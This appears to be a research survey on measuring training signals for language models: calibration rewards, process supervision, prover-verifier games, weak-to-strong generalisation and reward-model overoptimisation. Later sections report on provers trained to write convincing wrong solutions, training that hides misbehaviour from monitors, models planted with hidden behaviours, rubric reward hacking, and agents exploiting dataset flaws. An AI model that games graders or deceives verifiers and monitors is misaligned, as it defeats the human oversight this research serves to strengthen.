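Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The invented example below compares two ways it could decline to answer 40 of them.

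| | Answers everything | Declines 40 at random | Declines 40 well-chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| Errors avoided by declining | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Right answers lost by declining | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Accuracy falls in both cases. A developer who counted only wrong answers would see an improvement in both, although random declining loses one right answer for every error it avoids. The last two rows distinguish the cases and correspond to the sensitivity and specificity that *I-CALM* calculates by treating each refusal as a prediction that the model's guess would be wrong.

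Another good comparison holds the number of answers fixed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) ranks one method's answers by confidence and keeps only as many as the rival method gave. Neither method can then score better just by answering more or less often. The researchers also used a different language model to judge the final answers, in case the models had learned to exploit the judge used in training.

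Whether to tell the model about the penalty depends on what the developers want to learn. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering. It uses a penalty of 4 without telling the systems, to measure how they behave as sold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varies the penalty and asks models to state their confidence, without revealing the threshold that the penalty implies. This tests whether a model adapts its decisions to the stakes. A model could fail this test even if it can reliably identify its doubtful answers.

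### A reward for calibrated confidence

If a model states its confidence reliably, developers can avoid choosing one confidence threshold for everybody, because each user can ignore answers below their own. Rewarding only right answers does not train reliable confidence, because a correct guess earns as much as an answer the model knows.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

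R = a − (q − a)²

The first term is the usual reward for correctness. The second is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. With full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

The obvious worry is that the model could avoid the penalty by giving answers it knows are wrong, with zero confidence. To see why this does not pay, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

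p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term contains q, and it is smallest when q = p, so reporting honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any answer. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. With q = p, the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. The Brier penalty therefore encourages calibration without encouraging worse answers.

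This depends on the weight of the penalty and on the scoring rule. If the Brier penalty has weight λ, an answer with honestly stated confidence p has an expected reward of p − λp(1 − p). With λ = 2, that is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberate error with zero confidence, which scores 0, does better. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. When it is combined with the correctness reward at equal weight, a deliberate error does better than an honest answer unless p exceeds about 0.65.

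| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier penalty | Brier penalty with double weight | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove the result for the Brier penalty and extend it to other bounded proper scoring rules with a suitable weight. They warn that training on calibration alone could teach a model to always give wrong answers with zero confidence, which would earn a perfect calibration score.

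### Accuracy and calibration on familiar and new tasks

The proof is about incentives, and training can still harm accuracy in other ways, such as through competition for the same parameters. Damani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They also trained it on mathematics in a separate experiment.

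They measured *expected calibration error* by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging each group's gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tested each model on datasets outside its training task, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task (%) | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error, other tasks |
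|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and Brier | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: examples first, then correctness and Brier | 72.2 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

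On the trained tasks, the Brier penalty lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 0.2 points. A developer who looked only at these figures would see a small loss and no reason to keep the penalty. Calibration improved greatly, though an error of 0.21 or 0.25 on other tasks is still large.

The Brier penalty directly rewards calibration, so calibration error on the trained task is close to the signal's own score. A model could also lower its calibration error without learning which of its answers are doubtful. The model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA had a Brier score of 0.37, the same as its error rate, which is what we would expect if it claimed to be nearly certain every time. If it had claimed 63% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.23. The model trained with the penalty scored 0.21, so most of the improvement could have come from lowering every confidence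 by the same amount.

Other evidence shows that the model did learn more than this. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks. Damani and colleagues also had the model answer the same question many times and took a vote among the answers, weighted by confidence. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote. It is a useful independent test because the confidences improved voting, which training had not rewarded.

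They also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent. If a question has one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should not add up to more than 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar tasks they often exceeded it. The totals from the model trained with the penalty were still much closer to 1 than those from the model trained only for correctness.

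The last row of the table shows that a calibration score alone can miss a loss of accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, this model learned from 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model. It had the best calibration of all the mathematics models, but its accuracy on other tasks was 8.7 points below that of the model trained only for correctness, and also below that of the original model. Damani and colleagues suspect that learning from the examples made it forget other skills, so the reward itself may not have caused the loss.

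A separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is right is a strong alternative. It leaves the original answers unchanged, so accuracy can't fall. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the Brier-trained model. Its main drawback is that developers have to train and run a second large model. The Brier-trained model also takes more compute to run than the correctness-trained one, because it wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question rather than 92.

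Most of those extra tokens analyse the model's uncertainty, so the analysis might have produced the improvement without the reward. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model and removing it from the Brier-trained one. Even with the analysis, the correctness-trained model had a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA, while the Brier-trained model reached 0.09 without it, using only 113 tokens. The reward therefore produced most of the improvement.

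### Right answers with wrong steps

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, such as when two mistakes cancel out. This matters if a student will learn from the steps, or if the same reasoning will fail on the next problem. *Outcome supervision* trains a model on whether its final answer is right, while *process supervision* trains it on the steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the classic comparison. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The outcome-supervised model generated many solutions and learned from those with the right final answer. The process-supervised model learned to imitate solutions that people had written out in full.

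Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error on the whole test set. They also had people check 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model and mark the first serious mistake in each, if there was one. *Trace error* is the share of these solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They tested each model by taking a majority vote over 96 solutions, and again with a reward model, a second model that scored the solutions and helped select the best one.

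| Method | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) | Right answer with sound steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 61 |
| Process, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 69 |
| Outcome, reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 | 73 |
| Process, reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 | 81 |

The last column follows from the other two. Process supervision improved final answers by only 1.2 and 1.8 points but raised the share of problems solved by sound reasoning by about 8 points in both comparisons. Anyone who judged the methods only by final answers would have found little reason to pay people to write out the steps.

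The human checks were noisy because the checkers often disagreed. With majority voting, the outcome model's trace error was 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both checkers marked it, and 31.7% if one was enough. The process model's trace error was 4.8% and 18.0% under the same rules. The ranges overlap, but the process model did better under either rule, both with majority voting and with the reward model.

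Trace error was also a more independent measure than final-answer error. For models trained by reinforcement learning, including the outcome-supervised ones, Uesato and colleagues chose the best of five training rounds by final-answer error on the test set. This may have made the outcome models' final-answer scores look slightly better than they should, but it did not directly select for sound steps.

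In these experiments, training on final answers did not always damage reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues started with the process-supervised model and then rewarded right answers, trace error stayed almost the same, at 12.1% with majority voting, and final-answer error fell to 20.2%. They also trained reward models with only final answers as labels. To their surprise, these models' judgements agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels. Training against one of these models cut trace error to 5.5% without any human labels for individual steps. Developers may therefore be able to improve reasoning without supervising every step, but they would need to check the steps to know whether they had succeeded.

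### Solutions that people can check

A solution can be right at every step and still be too tangled to check in a reasonable time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using GPT-4-family models on school mathematics. When they first trained a model only to get right answers, its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible.

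OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that people given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Legibility fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most valuable.

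Their remedy was to train a large "prover" against a "verifier" that had used about a thousandth of the computation in pretraining. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. Training rewards it for right solutions that convince the verifier in the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that convince the verifier in the sneaky role.
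3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's next round of training.

After training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and people could judge its solutions just as accurately. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. A later paper, Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

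The prover trained directly against the verifier, so it could have raised the verifier's approval, which is the signal's own score, by learning tricks that worked only on a small model. People had no part in that training, so their improvement in the human test is much better evidence that the solutions became clearer. The test covered only one kind of reader, working under one time limit on easy mathematics.

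The benefit also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues note that badly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

This training could also do harm, because it teaches the same model to write convincing wrong solutions when asked. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws, but a developer considering this method should still measure the harm separately.

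Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" trains only for right answers. A "translator" then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the original prover-verifier method reached only 22.3%.

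That baseline makes the new method look better than it probably is. The untrained model scored 9.6%, so the baseline achieved about a quarter of the solver's gain, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' prover achieved half. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their baseline could not reason privately before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the shortfall. They also used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues did.

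The more serious limitation is that they measured the downside of legibility but not the benefit. The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but no human readers tried to find errors in them. The solver gave wrong answers to 43% of the problems, and the translator kept the solver's answer, right or wrong, 99.8% of the time. The training penalises the translator for making those wrong answers convincing to the verifier, which should help. But only a test like Kirchner and colleagues' could show whether people catch more of the errors after translation or find them more persuasive.

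## When the test labels share the supervisor's errors

School mathematics has reliable answer keys, but for many other tasks the labels come from a *supervisor*, a person or a model that makes mistakes. Developers usually train on most of the supervisor's labels and test on the rest, so the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. If an extra signal helps a model avoid those errors, the model's test score can fall.

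### An example with two students

Suppose a supervisor sorts 1,000 test items into two classes and gets 700 right. Developers train two student models on the supervisor's labels for other items. Student A gets only the labels, and student B also gets an extra signal.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the supervisor's 700 right labels | 660 | 650 |
| Copies the supervisor's 300 errors | 290 | 120 |
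| Agreement with the supervisor | 95% | 77% |
| True accuracy | 67% | 83% |

On the supervisor's labels, B scores 18 points lower than A, though it is really 16 points more accurate. A larger test set would give the same result, because the same supervisor would label the new items.

With two classes, a student is right when it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong one. As shares of all items,

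accuracy = agreement where the supervisor is right + disagreement where it is wrong.

For B this is 65% + 18% = 83%. With more than two classes, the sum is only an upper limit, because a student's prediction can differ from a wrong label and still be wrong.

The same two-class formula can be written as

accuracy = supervisor's accuracy + errors corrected − new errors made.

B corrects the supervisor's labels on 18% of the examples and adds errors on 5%, so it finishes 13 points above the supervisor. A corrects 1% and adds errors on 4%, so it finishes 3 points below. A student beats its supervisor only when more than half of its disagreements are right, and the agreement score doesn't measure this. A student that reversed 230 of the supervisor's labels at random would have the same 77% agreement as B, but its accuracy would be about 61%.

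If the student's agreement with the supervisor is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be copying some of the supervisor's errors. If agreement is lower than the student's own accuracy, the student is copying fewer than half of them.

Random labelling errors do less damage. If the supervisor's errors were unrelated to the students' errors, a student with true accuracy a would score 0.3 + 0.4a on average. B would score about 63% and A about 57%, which understates the gap but ranks them correctly. In the example, the order reverses because A has learned the supervisor's errors.

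### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
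2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

The researchers kept the correct labels for the final test, so they could measure something that developers with only a flawed supervisor could not. Their main measure was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also use:

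PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the ceiling in the invented example were 90%, B's PGR would be (83 − 70)/(90 − 70), or 65%, and A's would be −15%.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks converted to two-class questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Students trained only on the weak labels nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting preferences, it was usually about 10%.

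PGR should be read alongside the accuracies. In an image recognition experiment, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained two students. One reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. The first has the higher PGR, 58% against 42%, but the second is more accurate. PGR also doesn't account for how well the student did before fine-tuning. On chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse after fine-tuning than before it.

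### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a loss that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability for the first class, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as next-token loss. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half the predictions in each batch became 1, since the two classes were about equally common. They raised α from 0 to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students, over the first fifth of training. At α = 0.75, the extra term has three times the weight of the supervisor's labels, which corresponds to λ = 3.

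The loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own rounded prediction, with weight α on the latter. Suppose the supervisor gives the first class a probability of 0.3, but the student's prediction rounds to 1. At α = 0.75, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, whereas ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's true accuracy. A developer who had only the supervisor's labels would have seen the test score fall and could easily have abandoned the confidence loss.

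Using the supervisor's labels to choose a checkpoint also hurt performance. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest gave a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping based on held-out weak labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, this advantage was about 15 points with ordinary training but only 5 with the confidence loss. Some of the advantage may be due to chance, since the checkpoint was picked for having the highest true accuracy.

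The confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it gave little benefit or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It also did badly on some tasks where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. The rounding rule needs a small number of classes with known frequencies, so it doesn't suit tasks such as choosing a chess move.

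For chess, Burns and colleagues instead trained a series of increasingly large models, each labelling examples for the next. For chatbot preferences, they first trained the student on the text of the replies without the preference labels, and this added 10 to 20 points to PGR. They describe all these methods as proofs of concept.

The confidence loss can fail because it strengthens the student's existing beliefs, including false ones. Agreement with the supervisor falls whether those beliefs are true or false. The evidence that the loss worked on the language tasks comes from the correct labels.

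### Objections and later results

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be too optimistic. Future models trained on human text may be very good at predicting human errors, whereas the larger students in these experiments copied fewer of the small model's errors. The students had also probably seen human answers to similar questions in pretraining, which may have made the right answers easier to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses the second concern, because its students had seen no category labels in pretraining and still beat their supervisor.

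*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the correct function as the data grow. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would lead the student to copy the supervisor perfectly, bringing PGR to zero. A student's success may therefore depend on stopping training before it learns the supervisor's errors, and the supervisor's labels are a poor guide to when to stop.

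*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried the confidence loss on the much smaller GPT-2 models, using data about harmless replies, and found only a slight improvement. It set α to 0.2 because its small batches made the loss unstable, so it tested a much weaker signal.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the supervisor and fine-tunes a model on labels the model generates itself, using a method that favours labels reflecting a single concept. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

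*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that tests of these methods have used unrealistically clean data. Its datasets include prominent features that a model could mistake for truth, unbalanced classes, and questions the model cannot answer. The prominent features hurt every prompting and probing method it studied, and many methods were overconfident on questions about values. Combining methods helped only partly. The paper also warns that developers without true labels could miss such failures.

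The highest reported PGR comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive the PGR, which a program calculated from those labels. They were therefore selecting methods by their true test score, which developers without correct labels can't do. Some also exploited flaws in the datasets. On mathematics, for example, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.

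The evidence from other settings is mixed. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that the signal they drew from the base model was too weak, so a better version might still succeed.

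### Biased labels in fairness research

Machine learning fairness researchers had met the same problem earlier. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, which covered two groups of 500 applicants, each with 250 qualified people. The company judged everyone correctly except for 100 qualified applicants in the second group, whom it rejected. A model that copies these decisions scores 100% when tested against them, although its true accuracy is 90%. A model that judges every applicant correctly scores only 90%, so correcting the bias appears to lower accuracy by 10 points.

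Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this argument by adding a loss equal to the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probability of a positive label. Because nobody has unbiased labels for real hiring decisions, they simulated data with both a correct label and a biased one for each person. They trained on the biased labels and measured accuracy against each set of labels.

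Fairer models were sometimes less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but against the correct labels they were more accurate than a model trained without regard to fairness, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. The simulation assumes that the correct labels do not depend on group. This assumption does not make the argument circular, because it allows a gain in accuracy without guaranteeing one. As Wick and colleagues point out, a model that guesses at random is also fair.

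They then dropped the assumption, using data in which the true rates differed between groups. They took records of whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years, treated these as correct, and added simulated bias. The fairness methods lowered accuracy, even measured against the correct labels, when little bias was added, but raised it again when enough was added.

Some trade-offs remain even when the labels are right. If 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group are qualified, selecting half of each group must misjudge at least 10% of people. Better labels can help measure this loss of accuracy, but they can't determine whether equal selection justifies it.

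The main objection to Wick and colleagues is that somebody has to supply the correct labels. In the reviews NeurIPS published (2019), one reviewer criticised the paper because its experiments were all synthetic and its method assumed fair unlabelled data. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, though the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the execution.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also has to assume that an unknown, unbiased labelling exists, and that a biased but otherwise accurate person altered it. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the simulations and found that reweighting the training examples corrected bias in how the examples were chosen, but not bias in their labels.

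*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) provides stronger evidence from a real dataset of 856 school students, which records both people's predictions of how each student would do and the actual results. The researchers trained models on the predictions with various fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the predictions but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods that looked better on the first test did worse on the second. This is one small dataset, and the researchers note that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

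### Getting better test labels

The most direct remedy is to have experts label a small random sample of the test items. By the sample-size formula used earlier for paired runs, 50 to 80 labels would usually be enough to tell students A and B apart. The developers would need nearly 8,000 labels if two students gave different answers on only 10% of items and their true accuracies differed by one point. Experts also make mistakes. The people who checked reasoning steps for Uesato and colleagues often disagreed even about school mathematics. If the experts share the supervisor's misconceptions, their labels will favour the same wrong answers.

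Real outcomes, such as the students' results in *ABCFair*, don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they can take years to arrive and may exist only for some people. A bank, for example, can't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the usual correction, which gives more weight to cases that the decision rule was unlikely to select. This requires some random decisions, and the estimates become very noisy when the chance of selection is small. Outcome records can also be biased. Wick and colleagues note that using the reoffending data means assuming that no crime goes uncaught.

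Developers can also test the signal on tasks with checkable answers, or on tasks where they planted the right answer themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained students on a weak model's attempts at interactive tasks and scored the students by the task's own reward. The students beat their weak supervisors and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

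Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to tasks that nobody can check, especially if those are harder. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than before fine-tuning. A test of only easy puzzles would not have shown this.

The cheapest remedy is to ask experts to judge only the items where a student disagrees with the supervisor. This shows whether the student is more accurate than the supervisor, but it can mislead developers who are comparing students. The table assumes that B also corrects the ten errors that A corrects.

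| Labels used for the score | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels | 95% | 77% |
| Experts check each student's own disagreements | 96% | 95% |
| Experts check both students' disagreements and correct one shared set of labels | 79% | 95% |
| Correct labels | 67% | 83% |

In the second row, A still scores higher. The experts see its 40 new errors and B's 50, but they never check the 290 errors that A copied. Correcting one shared set of labels fixes the ranking, because B's disagreements with the supervisor expose 170 of the errors that A copied. The 16-point gap is then right, but both scores are still 12 points too high, because both students copied the remaining 120 errors. To find those, experts also have to check a random sample of the items on which both students and the supervisor agree. A sample of 100 should contain about 16 errors.

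## Monitors, detectors and reward models used in training

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor finished labelling before the student began to learn, but in reinforcement learning the labelling continues throughout training. An *overseer* (any person or model whose verdicts are used in training) grades each new answer, and the model being trained changes in response to both correct and mistaken verdicts. The overseer may be a monitor, a lie detector, or a *reward model*, which learns from people's past choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The overseer's verdicts nearly always become more favourable as training goes on, so developers have to find out what else has changed.

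### Three questions and how to test them

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Has the behaviour improved? | Measure how often the model misbehaves, before and after, with truth labels that had no part in training |
| Has only the verdict improved? | Compare the change in the verdicts with the change in the true rate, and check how much of the remaining misbehaviour the overseer still catches |
| Can other overseers still judge the model? | Measure how much of the remaining misbehaviour the untrained overseers catch, and how often they flag good answers |

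Experiments have shown that training on a monitor's verdicts can hide misbehaviour from that monitor, and sometimes from monitors not used in training. The third question therefore needs its own measurement, even if developers have kept some of their checks out of training.

Training on one detector and then testing the others, as proposed earlier for finding shared failures, covers all three questions if developers also measure how much less the model misbehaves. The experiment requires models with known faults. *AuditBench* (2026) built some by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each adopt one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

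The results of such an experiment are easy to misread because training removes some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. In the invented example below, a model gives 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after. Before training, 400 answers are bad, and the detector used in training catches 360 of them. After training, 50 are bad, and the same detector catches none of them.

| Bad answers examined | Caught by the untrained detector |
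|---|---|
| Before training, all | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Before training, only those the other detector missed | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| After training, if the untrained detector works as well as before | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| After training, if it has become worse | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The untrained detector's catch rate can fall from 80% to 50% without the detector getting worse, because training may have removed the bad answers that both detectors could catch. The fairer baseline is the 50% in the second row, which developers can calculate only if they ran both detectors before training. They also need enough bad answers after training, since a 50% catch rate measured on 50 bad answers has a standard error of seven percentage points.

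Developers should also judge a detector's threshold separately from its ability to rank answers. Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a set value. If training lowers the scores of good and bad answers by the same amount, the detector will miss more bad answers at the old threshold, but a lower threshold can fix this. AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank bad answers above good ones, would stay the same. If AUROC falls towards 0.5, the detector is losing its ability to rank answers, and changing the threshold will not restore it.

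### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement of how far an overseer's score can drift from the truth. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had three steps:

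1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.
2. The researchers optimised a language model for a proxy's score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
3. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

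The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues related the gold score R to d, the square root of the KL divergence (the quantity that a KL penalty limits) between the optimised model and the original. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a gold score of zero. The constant α reflects the early gain, β reflects how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it, and both depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gold score returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

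For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be written in terms of n, the number of answers. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score can't be used to find the peak, because the average proxy score of the best answer never falls as more answers are sampled. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. The prediction held, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

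Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

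Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The fraction is always positive, so the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Because it fell, the proxy must also have made errors of other kinds, such as favouring unusual answers that the gold model scored badly.

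### Later evidence on reward models and rubrics

Newer experiments support the general shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which need no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) developed a law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

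For open-ended questions, many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested two such graders. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, then had three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

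| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the outside judges before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% on both |
| New credits rejected by the judges, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the judges, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

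The rise in these rejection rates is better evidence than their level. An inaccurate grader will award some new credits by mistake even if the model learns nothing, so the 39% rejection rate at the first measurement partly reflects ordinary grading errors. HealthBench helps confirm the result because its scores came from neither the training grader nor the three judges.

The weak grader's own score was no use as a warning, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less compute than running the three judges. They generated answers with the rubric in the prompt, then calculated the probability the model assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' score.

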